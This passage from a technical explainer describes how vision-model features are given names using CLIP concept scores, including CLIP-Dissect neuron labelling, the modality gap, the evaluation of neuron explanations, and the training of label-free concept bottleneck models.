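# Learning a mapping from vision model features to CLIP concept scores

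## Why a vision model's features need CLIP to be named

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input. In an image classifier, most of the network turns pixels into a list of numbers, and a small last layer turns that list into a score for each class. Researchers who want to explain or reuse the classifier often keep everything before the last layer and freeze its weights. This frozen part is the *backbone*, and the list it produces for an image x is the *feature vector* f(x). For ResNet-50, a common network trained on ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 class labels), f(x) has 2,048 entries.

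The list clearly holds a good deal of information about the image, since a single linear layer can predict the class from it. People cannot do the same. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the list's length, saying that it is hard for anyone to digest thousands of numbers at once. Many of the entries also have no obvious meaning on their own.

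### What a single feature means

The usual way to find out what one entry (a "neuron" or "unit") stands for is to look at what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. Sometimes they share something obvious, but often they don't. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

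The same paper measures the problem by scoring each neuron on the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. A neuron that responded only to koalas would score close to 1. In each of five layers of a large CLIP image encoder, the best raw neuron scored 0.01. The paper also scored sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to reconstruct the same activations with only a few units active at a time. The best units of one type scored 0.57 to 0.73, even with no more units than the layer had neurons. When 71 people compared sets of images, their majority judgement agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Part of the contrast probably comes from the measure, since a raw neuron takes some middling value on almost every image and its score therefore averages over nearly all pairs, related or not. But the human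 judgements make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the measure.

Scale alone does not seem to make a vision model's units easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reached this result from more than 130,000 responses by over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine vision models.

A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons can also be polysemantic without any overlap, if the feature directions do not line up with individual neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats superposition as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish.

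As an example of misalignment, suppose that stripes in an image raise two neurons by equal amounts, while redness raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The first neuron responds to both stripes and redness, so no single word fits it. Yet half the sum of the two neurons gives the amount of stripes, and half their difference gives the amount of redness. Weighted sums of neurons are therefore a natural place to look for readable concepts, and a linear map is a set of weighted sums.

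The right sum may not exist. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) fitted linear readouts of bird attributes, such as wing colour, to an ordinary bird classifier. The readouts got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for networks trained to predict those attributes. Even when a good sum exists, finding its 2,048 weights takes either example images of the concept or some other link between features and words.

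### CLIP and the concept matrix

CLIP links images to text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors (embeddings) of the same length, so an image can be compared directly with a sentence. The measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each training batch of N pairs, the loss is low when the N true pairs have high cosine similarity and the N² − N false pairings have low cosine similarity. With N = 32,768, each image is compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

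A trained CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without any labelled examples of them. The user writes a caption for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and computes the cosine between the image's embedding and each caption's embedding. The user then multiplies the cosines by a learned factor (100 in the finished model) and applies a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50.

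"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" also found CLIP quite weak on satellite images, tumour detection, counting objects and traffic signs. CLIP's results also depend on how the text is worded. Using the caption template instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and the text encoder can't tell whether the word "crane" on its own means the bird or the machine. Any method that treats CLIP's scores as the standard inherits these weaknesses.

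Nothing in the recipe requires the captions to name classes. They can just as well name a *concept*, a short text such as "striped" or "in a tree". Running N images and M concepts through the two encoders gives a table with N rows and M columns, the *concept matrix* P. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, define its entries as

$$P_{i,j} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x_i$ is the i-th image and $t_j$ the j-th concept. Here is a small P with invented numbers:

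| Image | "striped" | "in a tree" |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra on open grass | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Koala in a eucalyptus | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Cooked lobster on a plate | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The scores make sense when compared within a column of the table. The zebra scores highest for stripes, the koala scores highest for being in a tree, and the lobster scores lowest on both. Comparing scores within a row is less reliable. For the lobster, zero-shot scoring multiplies 0.14 and 0.18 by 100 and takes the softmax of 14 and 18, which gives "in a tree" a probability of 98%. This happens because the softmax probabilities always sum to 1 across the given captions, even when none of them fits.

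### The modality gap

All six numbers in the table are small, and in this respect they are realistic. The koala's 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees between the image vector and the text vector, and that is the best match of the lot. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the space that they supposedly share. They named this the *modality gap* and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector,

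$$\Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i \Big\rVert = 0.82,$$

on 5,000 image–caption pairs, where every $x_i$ and $y_i$ has length 1.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of a typical score. Two random images have an average cosine of 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder, and two random captions average 0.51 in its text encoder, so the embeddings of each kind of input lie in a narrow cone. If these figures and the 0.82 describe the same embeddings, the average cosine between a random image and a random caption is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2, or about 0.15. Two unrelated photographs would then have a much higher cosine than a random photograph and caption, and quite possibly a higher one than a photograph and its own caption.

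Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that random initial weights place the two encoders' embeddings in different cones, and that training then keeps them apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings towards each other, the training loss went up. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews later experiments that found initialisation was not the cause. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) attributes the gap to the loss function, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes it to the unequal amounts of information in images and captions. In the experiments in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew.

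*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) explains that matched pairs score higher than mismatched ones, although both score far below 1. Concept scores are therefore useful for comparison, but a score of 0.28 does not mean that a concept is 28% present, or that it is absent.

A common remedy is to subtract averages. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean from the image embeddings and from the concept embeddings before comparing them. Subtracting the image mean removes each column's average from P (leaving aside any rescaling of the vectors afterwards), because $(x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot t_j = x_i \cdot t_j - \bar{x} \cdot t_j$ and the last term is the average of column j. In the small table the averages are 0.18 and 0.22. The lobster then scores about 0.04 below average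 on both concepts, and the false preference for "in a tree" disappears. The drawback is that every score becomes relative to the chosen set of images. If none of the images has stripes, some image will still have the highest score in the "striped" column.

### Concept bottleneck models and the cost of labels

The demand for concept scores came largely from *concept bottleneck models*, classifiers that first compute a score for each concept in a fixed list and then predict the class from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues write such a model as f(g(x)), where g maps the image to concepts and f maps concepts to the prediction (so their f is not the backbone). One of their examples grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that score, and the model then uses the corrected score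 to predict the grade.

Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck models did slightly better than a standard network on x-rays and somewhat worse on bird species, with an error of 19.9% against 17.5%. But the method needed the true value of every concept for every training image. Radiologists assessed the ten x-ray variables, and the bird collection has 112 usable attributes for 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million yes-or-no entries. The bird entries were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced each one with the majority vote for its species.

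In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) name this labelling as one of two obstacles to wider use of concept bottleneck models. The other is accuracy, which they say often falls well below that of a standard network. Their own ImageNet model uses 4,505 concepts, so labelling 1.28 million images by hand would take more than five billion judgements. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that dense concept labels for the task at hand are rarely available in practice.

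In principle, CLIP removes the need for human labels. The concept matrix has an entry for every image-concept pair, and computing it takes only a pass through two encoders. CLIP becomes the *teacher*, the model whose output replaces the human labels. Bottleneck models have since relied on CLIP so heavily that Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as a bottleneck of its own.

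### Three ways to borrow CLIP's words

The least invasive approach, Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect, requires no training and leaves the backbone unchanged. It records how strongly a neuron responds to each image in a collection, compares these responses with the columns of P, and names the neuron after the concept whose column fits best. However, it can only name what single neurons encode, and Oikarinen and Weng observe that not every neuron corresponds to a clear concept.

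A second approach trains new neurons instead of using existing ones. Label-free concept bottleneck models add a linear layer on top of the feature vector, the *concept projection* $W_c$, with one output per concept. Training adjusts the weights so that each output varies across the images like the matching column of P. Cosine-cubed similarity measures this match by taking a cosine between standardised scores, with extra weight on the highest ones. Adding a concept requires a new output and more training.

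Moayeri and colleagues map the entire feature vector into CLIP's space without using P during training. Their *aligner*, a matrix plus an offset, learns to predict CLIP's embedding of an image from the backbone's features for the same image. One can then compare the predicted embedding with CLIP's embedding of any text, so new concepts need no further training. However, the aligner learns to predict embeddings on the image side of the modality gap, and their similarities to text can be misread in the same ways as CLIP's own.

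Canizales and colleagues list the observations behind this kind of work: text encoders make concept vectors easy to obtain, CLIP aligns images and captions in a shared space, and another vision model's internal space can be mapped accurately into CLIP's. Only the last observation is about the other vision model, and the aligner depends on it completely, while CLIP-Dissect does not need it.

### Two senses of faithfulness

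When a trained output with the label "striped" gives a high score, there are two separate things one might want to know. One is whether the image really has stripes. A score that tracks this is *faithful to the concept*. Schmalwasser and colleagues give this sense a formal definition: a concept projection $\pi_\theta$ is faithful if its parameters θ achieve

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\, c)\big],$$

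that is, the smallest expected error against the true concept values c on images from the task in question. CLIP does not appear in the formula. Training against CLIP's scores minimises a different quantity, and the two coincide only if CLIP's mistakes are absent or of a harmless kind.

The other question is whether a score for stripes is *faithful to the backbone*, meaning that it reflects something the backbone itself represents or uses. A network may represent a property without ever using it, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe, a trained readout of a property chosen in advance, near the bottom of their scale of evidence. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

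A concept score can accurately reflect the vision model without matching the concept it is named for. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a teacher that outputs "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water. A projection trained on its labels will give high "boat" scores to empty lakes, though it may correctly show that the backbone represents water. Conversely, a projection might combine 2,048 features into an excellent stripe detector even though the classifier's decisions never depend on stripes. That projection would be useful to someone who wants to detect stripes reliably, but it would mislead someone asking why the classifier made a mistake.

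We can't answer either question from the finished classifier's accuracy, which papers on bottleneck models usually report first, because Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks made of meaningless random projections can reach competitive accuracy.

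## CLIP-Dissect: naming existing neurons by their activation patterns

CLIP-Dissect trains nothing and leaves the backbone unchanged. Its only inputs are a vision model, a set of N probe images and a list of M concepts. The images need no labels, and the user can choose them independently of the concepts. In most experiments, Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as concepts. They labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in less than four minutes, while Network Dissection, an older method that relies on images with hand-labelled pixels, needed more than four hours.

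### The three steps

The first step computes the concept matrix P for the probe images and the concept list.

In the second step, CLIP-Dissect runs the same images through the backbone and records how strongly neuron k activates on each one. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a neuron produces a grid of activations covering the image, which CLIP-Dissect averages into one number. The values for all N images form the list $q_k$.

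The third step compares $q_k$ with every column of P and gives the neuron the concept whose column is most similar:

$$\text{label}(k) = t_l, \qquad l = \arg\max_m \; \text{sim}(t_m, q_k; P).$$

Suppose a neuron has activations of 5, 1 and 0 on the zebra, the koala and the lobster from the table in the previous section. The "striped" column (0.24, 0.15, 0.14) ranks the images in the same order, while the "in a tree" column ranks the koala first, so "striped" is the better match.

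The values in $q_k$ come from the backbone and those in $P$ come from CLIP, so CLIP has no influence on what the neuron responds to but largely determines which word it gets. Some concept always has the highest similarity, so even a neuron with no clear meaning gets a word.

### Four similarity functions

Oikarinen and Weng compare four choices for sim. The simplest is the cosine between the neuron's activations and column m of P:

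$$\text{sim}(t_m, q_k; P) = \frac{P_{:,m}^{\top}\, q_k}{\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert \,\lVert q_k\rVert}.$$

Plain cosine similarity rewards agreement over all the probe images at once. It performs poorly, and Oikarinen and Weng think this is probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A rough calculation with invented numbers supports this explanation. Suppose that 50 out of 50,000 images show stripes, and that CLIP's "striped" score is 0.25 for those and 0.15 for the rest. The striped images then supply only about 0.3% of the column's squared length. Most columns are nearly constant in this way, so they have similar cosines with the neuron. Standardising the scores first, as cosine-cubed similarity does, reduces the problem.

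*Rank reorder* only looks at the order of CLIP's scores:

$$\text{sim}(t_m, q_k; P) = -\lVert q'_k - q_k \rVert_p.$$

Here $q'_k$ contains the neuron's activations, rearranged into the order given by column m. In the example above, the "striped" column leaves the list as (5, 1, 0), which gives a score of 0, the highest possible. The "in a tree" column turns it into (1, 5, 0), which gives about −5 with p = 3, the value of p Oikarinen and Weng use. They apply the function to the 5% of images that activate the neuron most. Only the order of CLIP's scores matters, so their small size does not affect the result.

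*WPMI* (weighted pointwise mutual information) starts from the set $B_k$ of images that activate neuron k most strongly, 28 of them in the experiments:

$$\text{wpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_{x_i \in B_k} \log p(t_m \mid x_i) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t_m).$$

CLIP assigns the probability $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ to concept m when it classifies image i with all the listed concepts as possible classes. The first term rewards a concept that has a high probability in all the top images. The second term penalises concepts that fit anything. Oikarinen and Weng estimate $p(t_m)$ by averaging how well the concept fits the top images of each neuron in the layer. If a layer has many neurons for different animals, a vague word like "animal" will score lower than a more specific one. A neuron's label therefore depends a little on the other neurons in its layer.

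WPMI needs a fixed number of top images, although the right number probably varies from neuron to neuron. *Soft WPMI* replaces the fixed set with a probability $w_k(x)$ that image x belongs to it:

$$\text{soft-wpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_{x} \log\big(1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t_m \mid x) - 1)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t_m).$$

An image with $w_k(x) = 0$ contributes $\log 1 = 0$, and an image with $w_k(x) = 1$ contributes the same amount as in WPMI. The derivation assumes that each image's membership is independent of the others. In practice, $w_k$ falls linearly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero after that.

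Although these weights are almost equal, the top image affects the score much more than the hundredth. The term for the top image is log(0.002 + 0.998p), and the term for the hundredth is log(0.03 + 0.97p). With 20,000 words competing, p is tiny for all of them, so a small rise in p adds about 15 times as much to the score in the top image as in the hundredth. The constants 0.002 and 0.03 also keep each term from falling too low, so a single image on which CLIP misses the concept can't ruin that concept's score.

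### A test on neurons whose names are known

Hidden neurons have no known correct label, but each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for one class. Oikarinen and Weng therefore tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the 1,000 class names as the concept list and counted how often the method picked exactly the right one. They repeated the test with different probe images, including Broden, the labelled collection that Network Dissection uses.

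| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| Soft WPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

Soft WPMI was the best with every set of images. The 95% is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Training pushes each output neuron to respond to one nameable class, and the list contained the exact name. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the WPMI settings that gave the best results on this network's final layer. The figure is probably closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy to expect for hidden neurons.

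### How much the label depends on the images and the list

The first and last columns of the table use the same neurons, CLIP version and concept list. Only the probe images differ, but soft WPMI gets 950 labels right in the first column and 462 in the last. A CLIP-Dissect label therefore depends on the probe images and the concept list as well as the neuron.

CIFAR-100 consists of small, low-resolution photographs, none of them of dogs or birds. Using these images, CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons in an ImageNet classifier. It identified a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP and the classifier rank images similarly by how much they resemble a heron. Network Dissection could not do this, because it needs images that contain the concept. But CLIP-Dissect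 mislabeled more than 60% of these neurons, and a user could not have told the right labels from the wrong ones by looking at the images that most activated each neuron.

The concept list also affects label quality. Oikarinen and Weng used a sentence encoder to measure the similarity between each label and the true class name, with identical texts scoring 1. Using ImageNet images, the average similarity was 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.42 with only 3,000. A list of single words can't contain "little blue heron", so the method has to assign a related word instead.

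Labels also depend on the probe images in Network Dissection, which predates CLIP-Dissect and doesn't use CLIP. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used it to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier with each of two image collections, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. One was "pool-table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The paper recommends probe images that resemble the model's training data, and the ImageNet column above is consistent with that advice.

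Labels can change even when the images come from the same source. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled the probe images 100 times with replacement and ran CLIP-Dissect on each sample. In ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label came up in 66.9% of the runs on average. The averages were lower for two more recent architectures, ViT-B/16 (51.2%) and ConvNeXt (53.7%), where covering 90% of the runs took between five and six different labels per neuron. Some of this instability is harmless, since the labels may be near-synonyms. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of probe images from 100 to 50,000, one neuron was labeled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage".

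Yan and colleagues also derive how large the random error can be. If similarity simply means the fraction of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured similarity is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2\,|D|}}$$

of the true one for every concept at once, where |C| is the number of concepts and |D| the number of probe images. With δ = 0.05, going from 1,000 concepts to 20,000 widens this margin by only about 13%, whereas cutting the images from 50,000 to 1,000 makes it seven times as wide. They have no such formula for WPMI, though in their simulations its error shrank at a similar rate. The formula also assumes that the probe images are a random sample of the images one cares about. It therefore covers the instability in the resampling experiment but not the fall from 95% to 46%, which came from switching to a different kind of image.

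### Labels for hidden neurons

To evaluate the labels for hidden neurons, Oikarinen and Weng took 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks, 500 in total. Two evaluators judged whether each label matched the ten images that activated its neuron most. Counting yes as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0, the average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng describe this as a good match for 65.5% of neurons, although many maybes could produce the same average. The second-to-last layer, which produces the feature vector, scored 0.695 in both networks, and the lowest score for any layer was 0.41. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons and opposite answers for 2.4%.

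A larger study with paid online raters had similar results. The average rating was 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels picked at random from the list got 2.61, which suggests that the raters were fairly generous, so the difference of about one point is more informative than the 3.57.

In early layers, CLIP-Dissect labeled a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". The chosen concepts tend to appear with the true ones in photographs. The method also gets no information about where in the image a neuron fires, and it completely missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds.

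The similarity score partly indicates how accurate a label is. Oikarinen and Weng set a cutoff so that labels above it averaged 0.75 in the human check and those below it averaged 0.53. About 78% of the neurons they examined in ResNet-50 were above the cutoff.

A weakness of both human studies is that the raters saw only the top ten images. Oikarinen and Weng noticed that labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but that images from the top 1% or 5% were often only loosely related. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that judging the top images amounts to measuring recall, the share of a neuron's strongly activating images that contain the concept. They imagine a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and active on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" gets a recall of 1, but so does "animal",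 because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. The overlap measure IoU, which divides the number of images with both the concept and a strong activation by the number with either, gives 1 to "pet" and 0.5 to "animal".

### Later evaluations

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's label without using the top images. It gives the label to an image generator and checks whether the generated pictures activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. Its main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph, so a useless label scores about 0.5. On output neurons, the true class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49, which shows that the test can distinguish good labels from bad ones.

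Kopf and colleagues applied this benchmark to 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six models. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) later repeated it with 100 neurons per model. The table shows the AUC of CLIP-Dissect's labels for the models both papers tested.

| Model and training data | Kopf and colleagues | Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.90 |
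| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 (scenes) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The two sets of results agree reasonably well. CLIP-Dissect works well on convolutional networks and noticeably worse on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also scored only 0.76 on DINOv3, a recent transformer trained on a non-public dataset. In the tests by Kopf and colleagues, the main competing method was INVERT, which picks labels from a dataset's existing annotations by maximising AUC. INVERT had a higher AUC on four of the six models, as one might expect since it optimises that measure.

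Both teams have an interest in the results, as the paper by Kopf and colleagues shares authors with INVERT, and Zaigrajew and colleagues are proposing a competitor, LINE. LINE has a language model repeatedly suggest labels and keeps the one whose generated images produce the highest activations. It reached an overall AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Part of that lead may come from LINE using the same image generator as the benchmark. Its scores fell when Zaigrajew and colleagues swapped the generator, though it stayed ahead. They also report that for 25% of neurons on average, the best label was not in the starting vocabulary of ImageNet class names, which further suggests that a fixed list limits the quality of labels.

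More fundamentally, AUC fails the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which randomly delete half of a concept's labels, or add superfluous ones, and test whether the measure falls. AUC is too lenient. Generated pictures of dogs would all activate the pet neuron more than most photographs, so "dog" would get nearly the same AUC as "pet". A neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers would likewise get a high score for "ruler" alone. A high AUC therefore means that the label names something that activates the neuron, but it doesn't show how much else activates it.

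Correlation over all images passes the checks. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used human raters to estimate this correlation for 100 neurons in each of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Because rating every image would have cost about $600 per label, they showed raters 90 images per label, favouring images where the neuron was active and where SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, detected the concept. They then corrected for the uneven sampling. CLIP-Dissect came second of five methods, with an average correlation of 0.16. Linear Explanations, a method from the same research group that fits labels to the whole range of a neuron's activations, came first with 0.195. Two newer methods built on language models scored about 0.12.

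A correlation of 0.16 means that the presence of the named concept accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The true value is probably higher, because rater mistakes, at a rate of about 13%, lower the measured correlation. Even so, a low correlation alongside AUCs around 0.9 is what one would expect if the labels describe a neuron's highest activations and little of the rest. It is unclear how far to trust the exact size of such correlations. Using SigLIP's scores in place of raters, the same study measured 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, while Zaigrajew and colleagues reported about 0.03 for that network's second-to-last layer. The two papers may convert SigLIP's output into concept scores differently, so the numbers are best compared within one paper.

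All of these evaluations test which images activate a neuron, but faithfulness to the backbone also depends on how the classifier uses the activation. Oikarinen and Weng have some evidence on this. A large weight from a neuron to a class in ResNet-50's last layer means that the classifier treats the neuron as strong evidence for the class, so if the labels are right, neurons with large weights should have labels similar to the class name. The correlation between weight and name similarity was 0.12 across all two million weights and 0.26 among the 50,000 largest. In another test, they guessed the predicted class for each image using only the label of the neuron that contributed most to it. This was correct for 10.3% of images, compared with 3.4% for labels from Network Dissection and 0.1% for random guessing. The labels therefore carry some information about how the classifier uses its features,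 but a single neuron's label is a poor guide to any particular decision.

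## Label-free concept bottlenecks: training one output per concept

CLIP-Dissect provides no score for a concept that no single neuron encodes. Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free models avoid this problem by starting from a list of concepts and training a new output for each one.

### Concepts, backbones and teacher

Oikarinen and colleagues generated the concept list with GPT-3, a language model. For each class in the task, they asked it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted concepts that were longer than 30 characters, nearly repeated another concept, or nearly repeated a class name, since explaining a prediction by restating the class is uninformative.

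Another filter removes concepts that seem to be absent from the training images. It averages the five highest CLIP scores in the concept's column of P and deletes the concept if the average falls below a cutoff, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.28 depending on the dataset. Because the filter relies on CLIP's scores, it can delete concepts that are present. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it deleted "legs" and "long legs", although the classes include cats, dogs, deer and horses.

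The backbones differ from one dataset to the next:

| Dataset | Backbone | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP's own image encoder, ResNet-50 version | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP's own image encoder, ResNet-50 version | 824 |
| CUB (birds) | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 211 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 2,202 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 4,505 |

Oikarinen and colleagues don't specify which CLIP model they used as the teacher to produce P. It was probably ViT-B/16, which they name as one of the two text encoders they used to find near-repeats. *AnyBottle* (2026) re-ran the method with ViT-B/16 as both backbone and teacher, and describes this as following the original configuration.

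When the same CLIP model supplies both the features and the concept scores, there is almost nothing to learn. If the feature vector is also the image embedding from which CLIP computes P, using the concept's text embedding as the output's weights reproduces the concept's column almost exactly. The match is imperfect only because CLIP first scales each image embedding to length 1. Such a run provides very little evidence about other vision models. The CIFAR models in the table are close to this case because their backbone is also a CLIP model. The bird, scene and ImageNet models provide better evidence of how much of a concept score comes from the backbone.

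### Training the projection

Before training, the method runs every training image through the backbone and through CLIP, and saves the feature vectors f(x) and the matrix P. This takes most of the computing time. A full run took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one GPU, but once the features and scores were saved, the remaining steps took less than four hours on every dataset.

The concept projection $W_c$ is a matrix with one row per concept and one column per entry of the feature vector. For ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts and 2,048 features, it has about 9.2 million weights. They start as random numbers. The output for concept k on image x is the dot product of row k with f(x), and the list of these outputs over all N training images is $q_k$. The training objective is

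$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \text{sim}(t_k, q_k), \qquad \text{sim}(t_k, q_k) = \frac{\bar{q}_k^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,k}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_k^{\,3} \rVert \; \lVert \bar{P}_{:,k}^{\,3} \rVert}.$$

The bar means standardising the list (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), and the exponent means then cubing each entry. The rest is an ordinary cosine, so the similarity lies between −1 and 1. Cubing preserves signs, whereas squaring would make a score far below the average look like one far above it. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the result, because a cosine does not depend on scale.

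Oikarinen and colleagues minimise L with Adam, a standard optimiser that lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps. They stop when the similarity on held-out validation images starts to fall, a sign of overfitting to the training images. They then delete every concept whose similarity on the validation images is below 0.45. A sparse final layer predicts the class from the remaining scores. On ImageNet, the resulting model reaches 71.95% accuracy, against 76.13% for the original ResNet-50.

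Each term of the loss involves only one row of $W_c$, so the concepts train independently except that they all stop at the same time. No term discourages two outputs from being similar, so if CLIP's columns for "zebra" and "striped" are similar, the two outputs will be too.

The similarity doesn't depend on an output's offset or scale, so the raw output has no unit. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each output over the training images. A score of 2 then means the image is two standard deviations above the training average for that concept, and a score of 0 means it is average.

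The choice of images also matters during training. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reuses the cosine-cubed loss but computes it within each mini-batch, the small group of images used in one training step. If a concept occurs in one image in a thousand, most small batches won't contain it, and the loss then rewards an output for matching CLIP's scores on images without the concept.

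### Why the scores are cubed

Oikarinen and colleagues cube the scores to make the similarity more sensitive to the highest-scoring images. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for six images, only one of which shows stripes. The third column is the CLIP score minus the average of 0.15, multiplied by 100 to keep the arithmetic simple. The last two columns show two possible outputs, both with an average of 0.

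| Image | CLIP's "striped" score | Difference from average (×100) | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on open grass | 0.24 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Koala in a eucalyptus | 0.15 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Cooked lobster on a plate | 0.14 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sailing boat | 0.13 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Bowl of lemons | 0.12 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Snowy field | 0.12 | −3 | −3 | −4 |

Output A gives the zebra the highest score but is erratic on the other images. Output B ranks the five images without stripes in the same order as CLIP, but it scores the koala higher than the zebra. A is the better stripe detector, because CLIP's small differences between lemons and snow probably have nothing to do with stripes.

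Both outputs have the same ordinary cosine with the third column. Each output has a dot product of 39 with that column and a squared length of 50, and the column's squared length is 104, so both cosines are $39/\sqrt{50 \times 104} = 0.54$.

Cubing turns the third column into 729, 0, −1, −8, −27 and −27. The zebra's share of the squared length rises from 78% to 99.7%, so the similarity now depends mainly on the zebra score. That score goes from 4 to 64 for Output A and from 2 to 8 for Output B. The cosine-cubed similarity is 0.66 for A and 0.12 for B, so only A would pass the 0.45 cutoff.

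Output A falls well short of 1 mainly because cubing turns the koala's −4 into −64. Cubing gives extra weight to images that score far above or far below average, and how much extra depends on the distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the 4.6% of images more than two standard deviations from the mean contribute 26% of a standardised list's squared length before cubing and 78% after.

### What the 0.45 cutoff means

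Oikarinen and colleagues chose 0.45 by hand as "a good indicator of a neuron being interpretable". This number needs to be converted before it can be read as a correlation.

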